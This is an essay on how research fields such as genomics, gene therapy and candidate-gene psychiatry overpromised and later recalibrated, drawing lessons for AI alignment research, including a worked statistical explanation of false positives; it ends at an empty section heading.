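# How research fields recover after overpromising, and what AI safety research can learn

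## What overpromising is and how research fields correct it

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that scientists could build a working artificial human brain, and that "we can do it in 10 years" (Fildes, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, BBC News). Ten years later, nobody had built one.

Overpromising means publicly forecasting results, dates or benefits that the evidence at the time did not support, even if the forecast later comes true. A well-founded forecast that fails through bad luck is not overpromising. After their promises fail, some fields recalibrate, which means they change their goals, methods, measures of success or management. Genomics, the mapping of neural wiring and the large brain projects have all done this, with mixed results, and parts of AI alignment research are doing it now.

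### Why researchers promise too much

Researchers starting a new line of work need money, staff and allies years before they have results, and can often offer only promises about the future in exchange. The study of this exchange is called the sociology of expectations. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) examined it at three scales: a single research project at the company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and protected the project; the rise of membrane technology, where a community formed around a product that did not yet exist; and the worldwide race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements, because once a manager or a ministry has planned around an outcome, the people who suggested it have to deliver it.

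According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a persuasive promise must answer a problem that people already think urgent, and it must be credible, which depends on the record and connections of whoever makes it. This rewards overstatement, because a promise is more attractive when the problem is larger and when there is no other solution. Joly's example is the molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops and were eager to present conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Dismissing alternatives in this way can do damage that outlasts the promise, because alternatives that nobody supports early on stop being viable. Joly thinks this happened to farming methods based on ecology once agricultural research had locked in on transgenic plants.

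In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied this process in retrospect, interviewing researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about their memories of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. New gene-transfer techniques had revived the idea around 1990, and one leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner". The regulatory committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because its founders had whole organs in mind and not, say, grafts of cells into the brain. As a small illustration of van Lente's point, the promise had already determined who would judge the technology.

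The interviews are also evidence about who believes promises. Brown and Michael borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough". Doubt is high among the people who do the experiments, because they see what goes wrong, and among outsiders and rivals who object to the work on other grounds. It is lowest among those in between, who use the knowledge without producing it. Scientists who have doubts in the laboratory still make confident claims when they have to raise money. The penalties for being wrong fall mostly on other people. Entrepreneurs gain from a rising share price straight away, while investors, patients and policymakers bear the later loss.

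One field's disappointment also does not reliably protect the next from overpromising. When Brown and Michael asked whether embryonic stem cells would disappoint as xenotransplantation had, a biotechnology researcher predicted the "same brick walls". A kidney surgeon who had lived through the xenotransplantation disappointment expected fewer obstacles, arguing that putting a pig kidney into a person goes against basic biology and stem cells do not. In a 2006 article excerpted in Balslev's *sociology of expectations*, Mads Borup and colleagues describe a "historical amnesia" in which hype focuses on what is new, so people overlook the continuities with earlier attempts.

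This evidence is only suggestive, because Brown and Michael describe their material as a small snapshot and people tend to revise their memories of old expectations to fit what happened later. The literature also suggests that promises can help a field. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde studied hydrogen and fuel cells and concluded that hype can break a waiting game, in which everyone holds back until someone else moves. A field that promised only what it could already prove might never get the money to do its research.

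### Hype, fraud and alarmism

If some exaggeration is useful and perhaps unavoidable, we need a way to tell when it goes too far. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of some piece of science, or of the evidence for those benefits. Whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends on two judgements. The first is how to weigh the conflicting aims of science communication, such as being accurate, being understood, helping people predict, raising enthusiasm and building trust. Enthusiasm should count for less when the audience is patients or ministers, who usually can't discount a hopeful paragraph the way experts reviewing a grant proposal can. The second judgement is how much evidence a claim needs, given the harm if it were false.

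Intemann's example is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about a stem-cell treatment that had "helped" a stroke patient to walk. The trial had eighteen patients and no comparison group, and it could test only safety. Six patients suffered serious adverse effects. The article did mention the trial's size and purpose, and the lead researcher warned against overselling it, so little in the text could be called a lie. Readers would still have come away believing that the treatment worked, which the trial could not show. This is why Intemann separates hype from fraud, which generally involves deliberate falsehood. Hype can be unintentional, and a writer can produce it just by leaving things out.

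She calls the pessimistic counterpart of hype alarmism. As with hype, whether a claim counts as alarmism depends on the stakes. In the late 1990s the biologist Patricia Hunt found that bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, damaged the eggs of her laboratory mice, and she later warned the public about it. Industry representatives called her an alarmist. The evidence on humans was thin, but manufacturers were using the chemical in baby bottles, and one can reasonably accept a lower standard of proof for such a warning. AI safety researchers can be guilty of both hype and alarmism, since they forecast remedies as well as dangers.

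Counting how often news stories mention benefits and risks, as several studies have done, is therefore not enough to detect hype. Intemann has doubts about North American coverage of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, even though 61.4% of articles discussed risks or concerns. Most of the articles dealt with medicine, though uses in agriculture were closer, and many of the worries concerned "designer babies", a remote prospect. She has the same reservation about the guidelines that the International Society for Stem Cell Research adopted in 2016, which call for researchers to give accurate, balanced and responsive accounts of their work. Balancing benefits and risks does not help if the account focuses on the wrong ones. Hype can also do harm when nobody believes it, because people who recognize an exaggeration may trust the speaker less.

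### Four errors behind failed promises

Four different errors can cause a field's promise to fail, and each needs a different correction, so knowing that a field overpromised is not enough to determine what it should change.

A field may be wrong about when it will reach its goal. Xenotransplantation missed its forecast date of 1996 by a wide margin, and by 2003 one of Brown and Michael's interviewees doubted that it would ever get a second phase. In March 2024 surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient. Whatever becomes of the technique, the original goal was not absurd, and the people who wrote it off were also making a forecast that could be wrong. A field can recover from a wrong date by being patient, provided that someone will fund the work in the meantime.

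A field may also use the wrong measure of progress. Intemann gives an example from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the *New York Times* published the running total of confirmed cases for every American state and county. The totals were informative about the past, but people deciding what to do next needed other figures, such as the number of active cases, the share of tests coming back positive and the remaining hospital capacity. A research field can have the same problem with counts of papers, genes or simulated neurons, which can rise without the field getting closer to its goal. When that happens, patience makes things worse, and the field needs a different measure.

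Weak standards of evidence are a different problem, because the reported results may not be real. Early in the pandemic, several national leaders praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a way to prevent or treat COVID-19, based on a few small studies whose design could not show whether it prevented infection. Intemann writes that people with lupus then faced shortages of the drug, some people overdosed, and some patients refused to join trials of other treatments. A field with weak standards has to require stronger evidence and then recheck the results it had accepted.

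The hardest error to notice is assuming that one achievement will lead to the next. A field that makes this error can meet every milestone on time and still fail to deliver what it promised. Researchers working on pig organs concentrated on hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, and expected the grafts to behave much like human ones once they had overcome it. They then ran into further immune barriers. Researchers on the large biological projects made a similar assumption on a larger scale, that a map would lead to understanding and then to cures.

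The errors overlap in practice. The 1996 date for xenotransplantation was wrong largely because the people who set it counted only one barrier when there were several.

### Why recovery is not automatic

The Hype Cycle, a popular model that the research firm Gartner has promoted since the 1990s, treats disappointment as just a stage, which implies that overpromising doesn't matter very much. Gerard, a critic of the model, traces it to a 1995 report by the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn, who adapted someone else's graph. The curve plots expectations for a technology against time. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* describes a trigger that arouses interest, which climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and may eventually reach a "Plateau of Productivity". Gartner says this usually takes three to five years and acknowledges that some innovations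 "fall off along the way".

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) used Gartner's placements of technologies over the years to extend an earlier analysis by the investor Michael Mullany. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread use, while many spread without going through this cycle. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into despondency never recover. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, had also searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They suggest keeping the idea that expectations can peak, fall and recover, though not necessarily the model itself.

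These figures transfer only loosely to research fields. Gartner tracks commercial technologies, its analysts decide where each one sits on the curve, and widespread adoption is not the same as scientific success. Science Media Centre Spain's guide for journalists, *How to spot hype in a scientific field*, is more optimistic about science. It says that overhyped fields more often than not lead to modest advances in the long run. Brown and Michael saw something similar in xenotransplantation and gene therapy, where the therapeutic promise was in doubt but parts of both fields had found steady niche uses in basic research. So a field can lose its main goal and survive as a set of tools. But no general law guarantees that a field at the bottom of the trough will recover, and by The Economist's numbers the odds are somewhat worse than even.

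People can also easily mistake a new slogan for a recovery. The law professor Timothy Caulfield describes successive promised revolutions in genetics, first in gene therapy, then in predictive disease genes, then in personalised or "precision" medicine, with the name changing as each promise proved impossible to keep. A field that renames its goal has recalibrated only if something else changes too, such as what counts as a result or who decides whether to continue. Disappointment can also spread beyond the group that caused it. Joly notes that the failure of gene therapy led scholars and public authorities to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

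### Alignment research and the questions for each case

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. It is more a collection of subfields than a single discipline. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. Researchers on scalable oversight study how people, often with the help of other AI systems, can supervise models whose output is too complex for them to check unaided. Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, and AI control aims to prevent serious harm even from a model that turns out to be misaligned. A smaller and older subfield studies the mathematics of rational agents. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their own teams. Philanthropies, above all Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until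 late 2025), fund much of the work outside the companies, and governments contribute through bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. Total funding is small compared with what the companies spend on making their models more capable.

Executives, donors and officials mostly use alignment research rather than produce it, so MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict that they doubt its promises the least.

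The histories of genomics, brain science and alignment differ in scale and subject, but the same questions apply to all of them. What did the field promise, and to whom? The audience matters because making a hopeful claim in a grant application is different from making it to a parliament. Did the failure lie in the date, the measure, the evidence, or the step from one achievement to the next? Who forced the change? Insiders usually know about the trouble first and have the most to lose by admitting it, so it matters whether the correction came from them, from rivals or from funders. What changed besides the language? How much money and time did the episode take, and what alternatives did nobody pursue in the meantime?

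## The Human Genome Project: medical promises and their slow fulfilment

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters. American planners budgeted about $3 billion over fifteen years, starting in 1990, and the project ended in 2003, two years early. Few large scientific projects have kept their technical promises so well, but the medical promises were fulfilled more slowly. Cooper and Paneth (2020) argue that the project encouraged people in genomics to see themselves as transforming all of medical research, and to promise health benefits on the same scale.

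### What the project's leaders promised

In May 1999 Francis Collins, director of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, gave the annual Shattuck Lecture to the Massachusetts Medical Society. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) illustrated the medicine he expected with an imaginary patient in 2010. John is a healthy 23-year-old who smokes and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. He takes fifteen genetic tests from one cheek swab. A week later he learns that his lifetime risks are 70% for coronary artery disease, 23% for colon cancer and 40% for lung cancer, between two and a half and six times the usual levels. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. John stops smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

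Collins also gave good reasons in the lecture to doubt this story. He called the genetics of common diseases a formidable task and warned that new drugs and gene therapies would generally need many more years of research. He also discussed hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. Doctors could not use a genetic test to predict how a carrier would fare, because some carriers suffer severe organ damage and others show no signs at all. This was true even though the disease seems ideal for genetic screening, since it is common, a few mutations cause most of it, and doctors can treat it by drawing blood. If one gene with a strong effect predicted so poorly, there was reason to doubt that John's doctor could predict much from many genes with weak effects. Collins also noted that three of the genes in John's results were hypothetical.

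The next promises reached a much larger audience. On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced a first survey of the genome, with Collins beside him and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project. According to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", and that it was conceivable our grandchildren would know cancer only as the name of a constellation. Venter spoke of "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero within our lifetimes. Ten years later, in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), Collins admitted that he had been "somewhat embarrassed" that day, because the sequence was still unpublished and much of the analysis remained to be done.

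In February 2001, Collins and McKusick (2001) told doctors in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* that genetic prediction of disease and drug response would reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so". The institute published a modified version for general readers, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian). This version forecast predictive tests for many common conditions by 2010. By 2020, it forecast gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness, and a molecular profile of every tumour to guide its treatment.

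### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A finished human sequence | 2003 | Kept |
| First genes for some of the most common illnesses | About 2006 to 2008 | Kept; large genetic surveys began to find them in 2005 |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Companies sold them, but most predicted little |
| Drugs matched to a healthy person's genes that bring heart risk down to normal | 2010 | Missed |
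| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Kept in 2008 for health insurance and employment, though not for life insurance |
| Genetic prediction of drug response as standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | Partly kept; routine for some HIV and cancer drugs, unusual for most others |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2020 | Largely missed; the best-known success treats high cholesterol |
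| A molecular profile and matched treatment for every tumour | 2020 | Partly kept; routine in lung cancer and some others |
| Potentially no cancer deaths | "During our lifetimes" | Still open, but cancer kills more than 600,000 Americans a year |

Collins judged his own predictions more favourably. In his 2010 article he reproduced an old slide with six predictions for that year and judged that all had come true, "with some caveats". But three of the six were about law, access and public debate: a ban on genetic discrimination, unequal access to genetic medicine, and argument over the testing of embryos. The prediction about genetic tests required only that they be available for a dozen conditions, whether or not the results were useful to patients. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, assessed the predictions in the Shattuck Lecture instead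 and concluded that they had failed. For John's story to come true, the tests had to work, and his health had to improve because of them. That standard is fairer because the public had heard about improvements in health. Collins conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

### The ten-year reckoning

A direct test of John's cheek swab appeared in February 2010, in *Association between a literature-based genetic risk score and cardiovascular events in women*. By then geneticists were running genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test up to millions of genetic variants across many people for links with a trait. Paynter and colleagues (2010) collected 101 variants that such studies had linked to cardiovascular disease or its risk factors. They counted how many risk-raising copies of these variants each of 19,313 initially healthy white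 women carried. Over a median of 12.3 years, the women had a total of 777 heart attacks, strokes, artery-opening procedures and cardiovascular deaths.

Adjusted only for age, the score had a small effect. Ten-year risk was 3% in the third of women with the lowest scores and 3.7% in the third with the highest. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for things doctors already measure, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The c index, a standard measure of how well a score separates people who fall ill from people who don't, did not change. Asking about family history still helped. The study covered only women of one ethnic group and the variants known by mid-2009, and later scores that add up hundreds of thousands of variants do better. But in 2010, the year in which Collins had set his story, a doctor would have learned more about John's risk of heart disease by asking about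 his relatives than by ordering this kind of genetic test.

Zimmerman (2010), in *Promises, Promises*, reported that the New York Times marked the tenth anniversary of the White House ceremony by citing the finding as a sign that most of the big medical hopes remained unfulfilled. Geneticists were also criticising their own field. Evans, Meslin, Marteau and colleagues (2011), in *Deflating the genomic bubble*, warned that exaggerated expectations could undermine the legitimacy of genomics and divert money from better ways of preventing disease.

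Their main objection was to risk prediction itself, and better technology would not fully answer it. Most variants linked to common diseases change a person's risk only slightly. For a rare disease, even a doubled risk may not matter much. An American's lifetime risk of Crohn's disease is about 1 in 1,000, and it is hard to see what a patient should do on learning that theirs is 1 in 500. For a common disease, everyone's risk is high enough for the usual advice to apply. There was also little evidence that learning about a genetic risk leads people to make lasting changes to their diet or exercise habits. If such news did change behaviour, it could also do harm, because about as many people would learn of a lowered risk as of a raised one, and a smoker with a reassuring lung cancer result might well carry on smoking.

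Evans and colleagues blamed the hype on researchers, who gained funding, jobs and fame from it; governments, which wanted economic growth; companies, which sold tests directly to consumers; and the press, which raised hopes further. Evans and colleagues wanted scientists to make responsible claims and doctors to wait for good evidence before using new tests. They also asked funders to reconsider the balance between genomics and research on behaviour, because smoking, inactivity, overeating and alcohol cause so many early deaths in rich countries. They still expected genomics to bring great benefits, but over decades and mostly through a better understanding of how diseases work.

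Eric Lander, a leader of the genome project and director of the Broad Institute, defended the field but acknowledged the hype. Harvard Magazine's *Scientists examine the impact of the human genome map, 10 years later* (2011) reports that he said researchers knew of about 1,100 genes associated with common diseases, up from 20 a decade earlier. He thought real scientific revolutions took several decades, and pointed out that sixty years passed between the germ theory of disease and the successful use of antibiotics. In a later opinion article for The Boston Globe, excerpted in BioSpace's *Hype Vs. Hope In Medical Research*, he asked whether genomic medicine was overhyped and answered "a clear yes — and a resounding no".

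Lander was right about the pace of medicine, but he was less convincing in 2011 when he attributed the excessive optimism to journalists and the public, because scientists had set many of the dates. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease* quotes Collins in 2000 predicting "a complete transformation" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. In his tenth-anniversary commentary, *A genome story*, Collins hoped for a growing list of health benefits over the next one or two decades, "or however long it takes". He told Big Think he hoped he had never promised to overturn medicine within a year or two. He does not seem to have promised that, but he did set John's appointment only eleven years ahead.

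The sequence arrived early, and disease genes followed roughly on time. Forecasters got the later dates wrong because they assumed that knowing the genes would soon allow doctors to predict illness, and that predictions would change what doctors and patients did.

### The 2011 plan

The institute responded to the first decade with a new plan for the field, *Charting a course for genomic medicine from base pairs to bedside* (Green and Guyer, 2011). It divided the work into five domains: the structure of genomes, the biology of genomes, the biology of disease, the science of medicine, and the effectiveness of health care. Green and Guyer reasoned that the best route to better health, over time, was to understand normal biology first, then disease, and then treatment. But they allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing a cancer drug from a tumour's genetic profile without fully understanding the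 disease.

Green and Guyer wrote that profound improvements in health care "cannot realistically be expected for many years". Their chart of expected achievements in each period showed large gains in health care only after 2020. This was a real change of position for their institute, which Collins had led until 2008. Over the previous decade, as sequencing became cheaper, the institute had also shifted some of its spending from large-scale sequencing to finding out what the genome does.

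The recalibration was incomplete. The chart was a sketch, with hypothetical dots standing for accomplishments, and it did not specify what result would count as failure. The promise was also very easy to keep, because it was only for some time after 2020. Shanks (2011), in *More on the Prospects for Genomic Medicine*, called the new vision more prosaic and undoubtedly more realistic, but repeated the sceptics' complaint that the response to failed theories is always a call for more data.

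The plan did not restrain politicians for long, either. In 2015 President Obama launched a Precision Medicine Initiative, which included a study that aimed to recruit a million volunteers. By then Collins was in charge of the whole National Institutes of Health (NIH). Joyner and Paneth trace the story told about precision medicine to the Shattuck Lecture.

### What arrived

The cost of sequencing fell faster than almost anyone had expected. Collins put the drop at about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and by 2022 sequencing a human genome cost roughly $500. His laboratory and several others had spent years and an estimated $50 million searching for the cystic fibrosis gene before they found it in 1989. By 2010 he thought a good graduate student with the right DNA samples and a sequencer could find it in a few days.

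Patients with rare disorders caused by a single gene gained most directly. In 1999 Collins counted just over 100 disease genes found by the main mapping method of the time. By 2011, according to Green and Guyer, geneticists had found the genes for roughly 3,000 single-gene diseases. Families who had gone from one specialist to another for years could now often get a diagnosis, though many of these diseases still have no treatment.

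Cancer medicine also changed, because a tumour's mutations can show which drug will work. The 2001 forecasters already had a good example in imatinib, a drug then in early trials that blocks the product of an abnormal gene that causes chronic myelogenous leukaemia. By 2010 doctors also had gefitinib and erlotinib, which help lung cancer patients whose tumours carry particular mutations, and a test that predicts whether some women with breast cancer need chemotherapy. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but less smoking and earlier detection account for much of the decline, so genomics can explain only part of it.

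For common diseases, the best argument for the project is now that it helps researchers choose drug targets. Only about one in ten drug programmes that enter clinical trials leads to approval. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested whether genetics could improve those odds. They took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database and looked for human genetic evidence linking the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Among pairings that reached clinical trials, those with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase to the market as those without it. The figure was 3.7 when the evidence came from single-gene diseases.

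Minikel and colleagues found that most of the genetic support came to light retrospectively, so the 2.6 figure does not mean that genomics has multiplied the supply of new drugs by that amount. Of 38 marketed pairings with GWAS support and a known launch year, 18 gained that support only in or after the year of launch. The study is therefore good evidence that genetics can identify drugs that are more likely to succeed, but much weaker evidence that companies have used it to do so. At the end of 2022, companies were testing only 1.1% of the genetically supported pairings they could have pursued.

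The data are also rough, as the essay *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* (2026) shows. The database lists the target of statins as a success three times, for three near-synonyms of high cholesterol. It lists bempedoic acid, which has been sold in the United States since 2020, as still in preclinical research. The analysis also ignores whether the genetic evidence favours blocking a target or activating it. Random errors would probably hide a real effect, while duplicated successes could inflate one. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than 2.6, but some advantage seems likely.

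### Gene therapy's setback and return

Gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells, had a similar but harsher history. American trials began in 1990 amid great publicity. In 1995 a panel led by the geneticists Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reviewed the field for the NIH. It found that no trial had yet definitively shown a benefit to patients, and that researchers and their sponsors had oversold the results. The panel recommended that researchers return to basic questions, especially how to get genes into the right cells safely and how the target diseases work.

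That was sound scientific advice, but it did not by itself make trials safer, and they continued. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a partial form of a liver disorder controlled with diet and drugs, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors gave him a modified virus carrying the missing gene. The virus set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days after receiving it. Investigators found that the team had failed to report earlier side effects properly and that the lead researcher had a financial stake in a company that stood to gain. Regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials. In their forecasts for 2020, Collins and colleagues promised nothing from gene therapy, noting that it had suffered a series of disappointments and gone back to "wrestling with basic scientific questions".

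The basic work took decades. Researchers developed safer viruses, and later fat particles that carry gene-editing tools into the liver. In late 2023 British and then American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor, a tool that changes a single letter of DNA. Researchers had built it in about six months for his mutation alone. His disorder was in the same family as Gelsinger's. He could soon eat more protein and needed less medication, though it was too early to call him cured.

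Gene therapy achieved its original goal, at least for some diseases, roughly thirty years after the first trials. This required patience, better delivery methods and stricter supervision of trials. Treatments remain rare and expensive. Casgevy's list price in the United States is $2.2 million.

### Genomic medicine in 2026

Genomics is now a routine part of care for children with unexplained disorders, pregnant women having blood tests for chromosomal conditions, and many people with cancer. A healthy 23-year-old with high cholesterol would still get much the same care without a genetic test. Genetic findings have also led to some drugs for common diseases. People with rare mutations in the gene PCSK9 have very low cholesterol and little heart disease, and drugs that mimic this effect are on the market. Another drug, asundexian, mimics an inherited shortage of the clotting protein factor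 XI, and in a late-stage trial it reduced repeat strokes without increasing major bleeding.

The finding about genetically supported drugs has become a new promise, and according to the 2026 essay, biotechnology founders use it in their pitches. The essay's author, who has used the figure in talks to promote human genetics, writes that geneticists know how much the quality of "genetic support" varies but that people outside the field often miss this. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict that investors doubt the figure less than the people who produce such evidence do.

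Governments have made larger commitments. In 2011 the US genome institute thought doctors might order a full genomic panel as routinely as a blood test within a decade. Its 2020 plan made much the same prediction for 2030. In 2025 the British government said every newborn in England would have their genome sequenced within ten years, so that the health service could predict and prevent disease.

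## Candidate genes: how genetics replaced its standards of evidence

The forecasts of genomic medicine depended on knowing which genes raise the risk of which common diseases. In 2000 researchers mostly did not know this, although journals had already reported hundreds of links between single genes and conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and heart disease. Most of those links were false. Geneticists eventually changed their standards of evidence, and their results have been far more reliable since.

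### A plausible gene for depression

In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a common variant of a gene that they have a biological reason to suspect, then check whether people with a disease carry the variant more often than people without it. This was sensible in the 1990s, when nobody could afford to scan every volunteer's whole genome, but testing one variant was cheap and any team with stored blood samples and a questionnaire could do it. The method worked when a variant had a large effect, as with the APOE variant that greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

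For depression, the obvious candidate was the serotonin transporter gene. Its protein carries serotonin, a chemical messenger, back into nerve cells, and the most widely prescribed antidepressants block that protein. Next to the gene is a stretch of DNA called 5-HTTLPR, and its short version appears to reduce production of the transporter, according to the review article *Depression research*. Early studies linked this version to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results.

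In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested that the gene might matter only for people under stress. They studied 847 New Zealanders aged 26. Among those who had recently been through four or more stressful events, such as losing a job or getting divorced, 33% of people with at least one short copy had been depressed in the past year, against 17% of people with two long copies. Among people with few stressful events, the gene made little difference. Only about 130 people had been through four or more events, so the most striking comparison was based on a small group.

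By 2018 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* (Dick, 2015) describes an exponential rise in such studies after Caspi's work, as researchers from many backgrounds added a genetic measure to projects they were already running.

### The replications fail

Researchers had reason to be careful before Caspi's paper came out. In 2002, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed reported links between common variants and diseases of all kinds. Of the 166 links that researchers had tested at least three times, only six held up consistently.

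Neil Risch, Kathleen Merikangas and colleagues tested the depression finding in 2009 by combining 14 studies with a total of 14,250 participants. They found that people who had been through more stressful events were more likely to be depressed, as Caspi's team had reported. The gene made no difference, alone or in combination with stress. The US National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the work, announced the result in *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All*.

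Supporters of the hypothesis objected that Risch's team had used only a quarter of the relevant studies, and larger reviews seemed to prove them right. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, lists three, which covered 54 studies in 2011, 81 in 2014 and 51 in 2018. All three supported an interaction between the gene and stress, though the effect in the last was small (an odds ratio of 1.18, where 1 means no effect). But in another 2018 analysis, Robert Culverhouse and colleagues asked research teams to reanalyse their original data to a common plan. Their main estimate was an odds ratio of 1.05, with a margin of error from 0.91 to 1.21, so they could not distinguish it from no effect.

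The most likely reason for the disagreement is that journals had published a biased selection of results. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed the first decade of studies on genes and environments in psychiatry, up to 2009. They found that 96% of first reports were positive but only 27% of replication attempts were, and that the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. Averaging biased results gives a biased estimate, and adding more studies with the same bias only makes the estimate look more precise.

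In 2019 Richard Border, Keller and colleagues tested candidate genes for depression on their own samples instead of relying on published results. They chose 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression, and registered their main analysis in advance. According to the Slate Star Codex post *5-HTTLPR* (2019), they counted about 450 earlier studies of the serotonin variant alone, most of them positive. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, though the largest could show only whether a gene had a direct effect. To test combinations of genes and stress, they used data on up to about 115,000 people per analysis from the UK Biobank, a health database of volunteers.

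The team tested eight measures of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse, trauma in adulthood and poverty. Only one of the 16 variants they tested individually passed even a lenient threshold for a direct effect, and each copy of it changed the score for current symptoms by less than 2%. No combination of a variant and a kind of adversity passed the threshold. The 18 genes as a group were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes were.

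Border's team used a simulation to test whether crude questionnaire measures of depression and trauma in large databases could have hidden real effects. They replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma with coin tosses. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of finding. The effect of a known cause was also clear in the questionnaire data, where childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 65%. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Border called efforts to find a single gene or handful of genes for depression "doomed to fail". Keller stressed that depression is still heritable, through a great many variants with minuscule effects.

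### Why small studies found so much

The effects are small enough that chance and selective publication together can explain most of the positive results. Suppose a variant explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait. In a sample of N people, the usual test statistic for this variant averages about √(0.001 × N), which is 0.92 for 847 people. The statistic has to exceed 1.96 to reach the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, and random variation pushes it that high only about 15% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect is called the study's power.

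Geneticists who scan the whole genome use a much stricter threshold. They are in effect testing about a million independent common variants, and even if none had any effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives. They therefore divide 0.05 by a million, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan to at most 5%. The test statistic has to exceed 5.45 to pass this threshold, and 80% power requires an extra margin of 0.84, so a study needs (5.45 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.001, or about 39,600 people.

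Suppose one in every thousand links that researchers test is real. With 847 people and the 0.05 threshold, a thousand tests yield on average 0.15 true positives and about 50 false ones, so only 0.3% of the positives are real. With 39,600 people and the genome-wide threshold, a thousand tests yield on average 0.8 true positives and 0.00005 false ones. The table also shows what happens if researchers change only the sample size or only the threshold.

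| Sample | Threshold | Power | Share of positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 39,600 | 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 2% |
| 847 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003% | 6% |
| 39,600 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 80% | More than 99.9% |

Genetics needed both larger samples and a stricter significance threshold, because a large study still gives mostly false positives at the old threshold, and a small study finds almost nothing at the strict one.

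The assumption of one in a thousand seems fair even to researchers who chose their genes for good biological reasons, because Border's finding that the favourite genes did no better than others suggests that those reasons helped very little. If their guesses had been right one time in ten, about a quarter of the positives from the small design would have been real. How far to trust a positive result depends on how likely the link was beforehand and on the study's power. A team can't improve either by running fewer tests, so it doesn't matter much that a candidate-gene study tests one variant while a genome scan tests a million.

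Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 847 people, a variant has to appear to explain at least 0.45% of the variation to pass the 0.05 significance threshold. A variant that really explains 0.1% can therefore pass only if chance inflates its effect more than fourfold. A second team that relies on the inflated figure to choose its sample size will recruit too few people and probably fail to replicate the result. Duncan and Keller found that the typical study of genes and environments had only 345 participants.

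In practice, things were probably worse. Detecting an interaction between a gene and stress usually takes more participants than detecting a direct effect, and researchers could try several outcomes and subgroups and report whichever gave a positive result. Any field that runs many weak tests, including mechanistic interpretability, can produce false positives in the same way.

### Bigger samples and stricter rules

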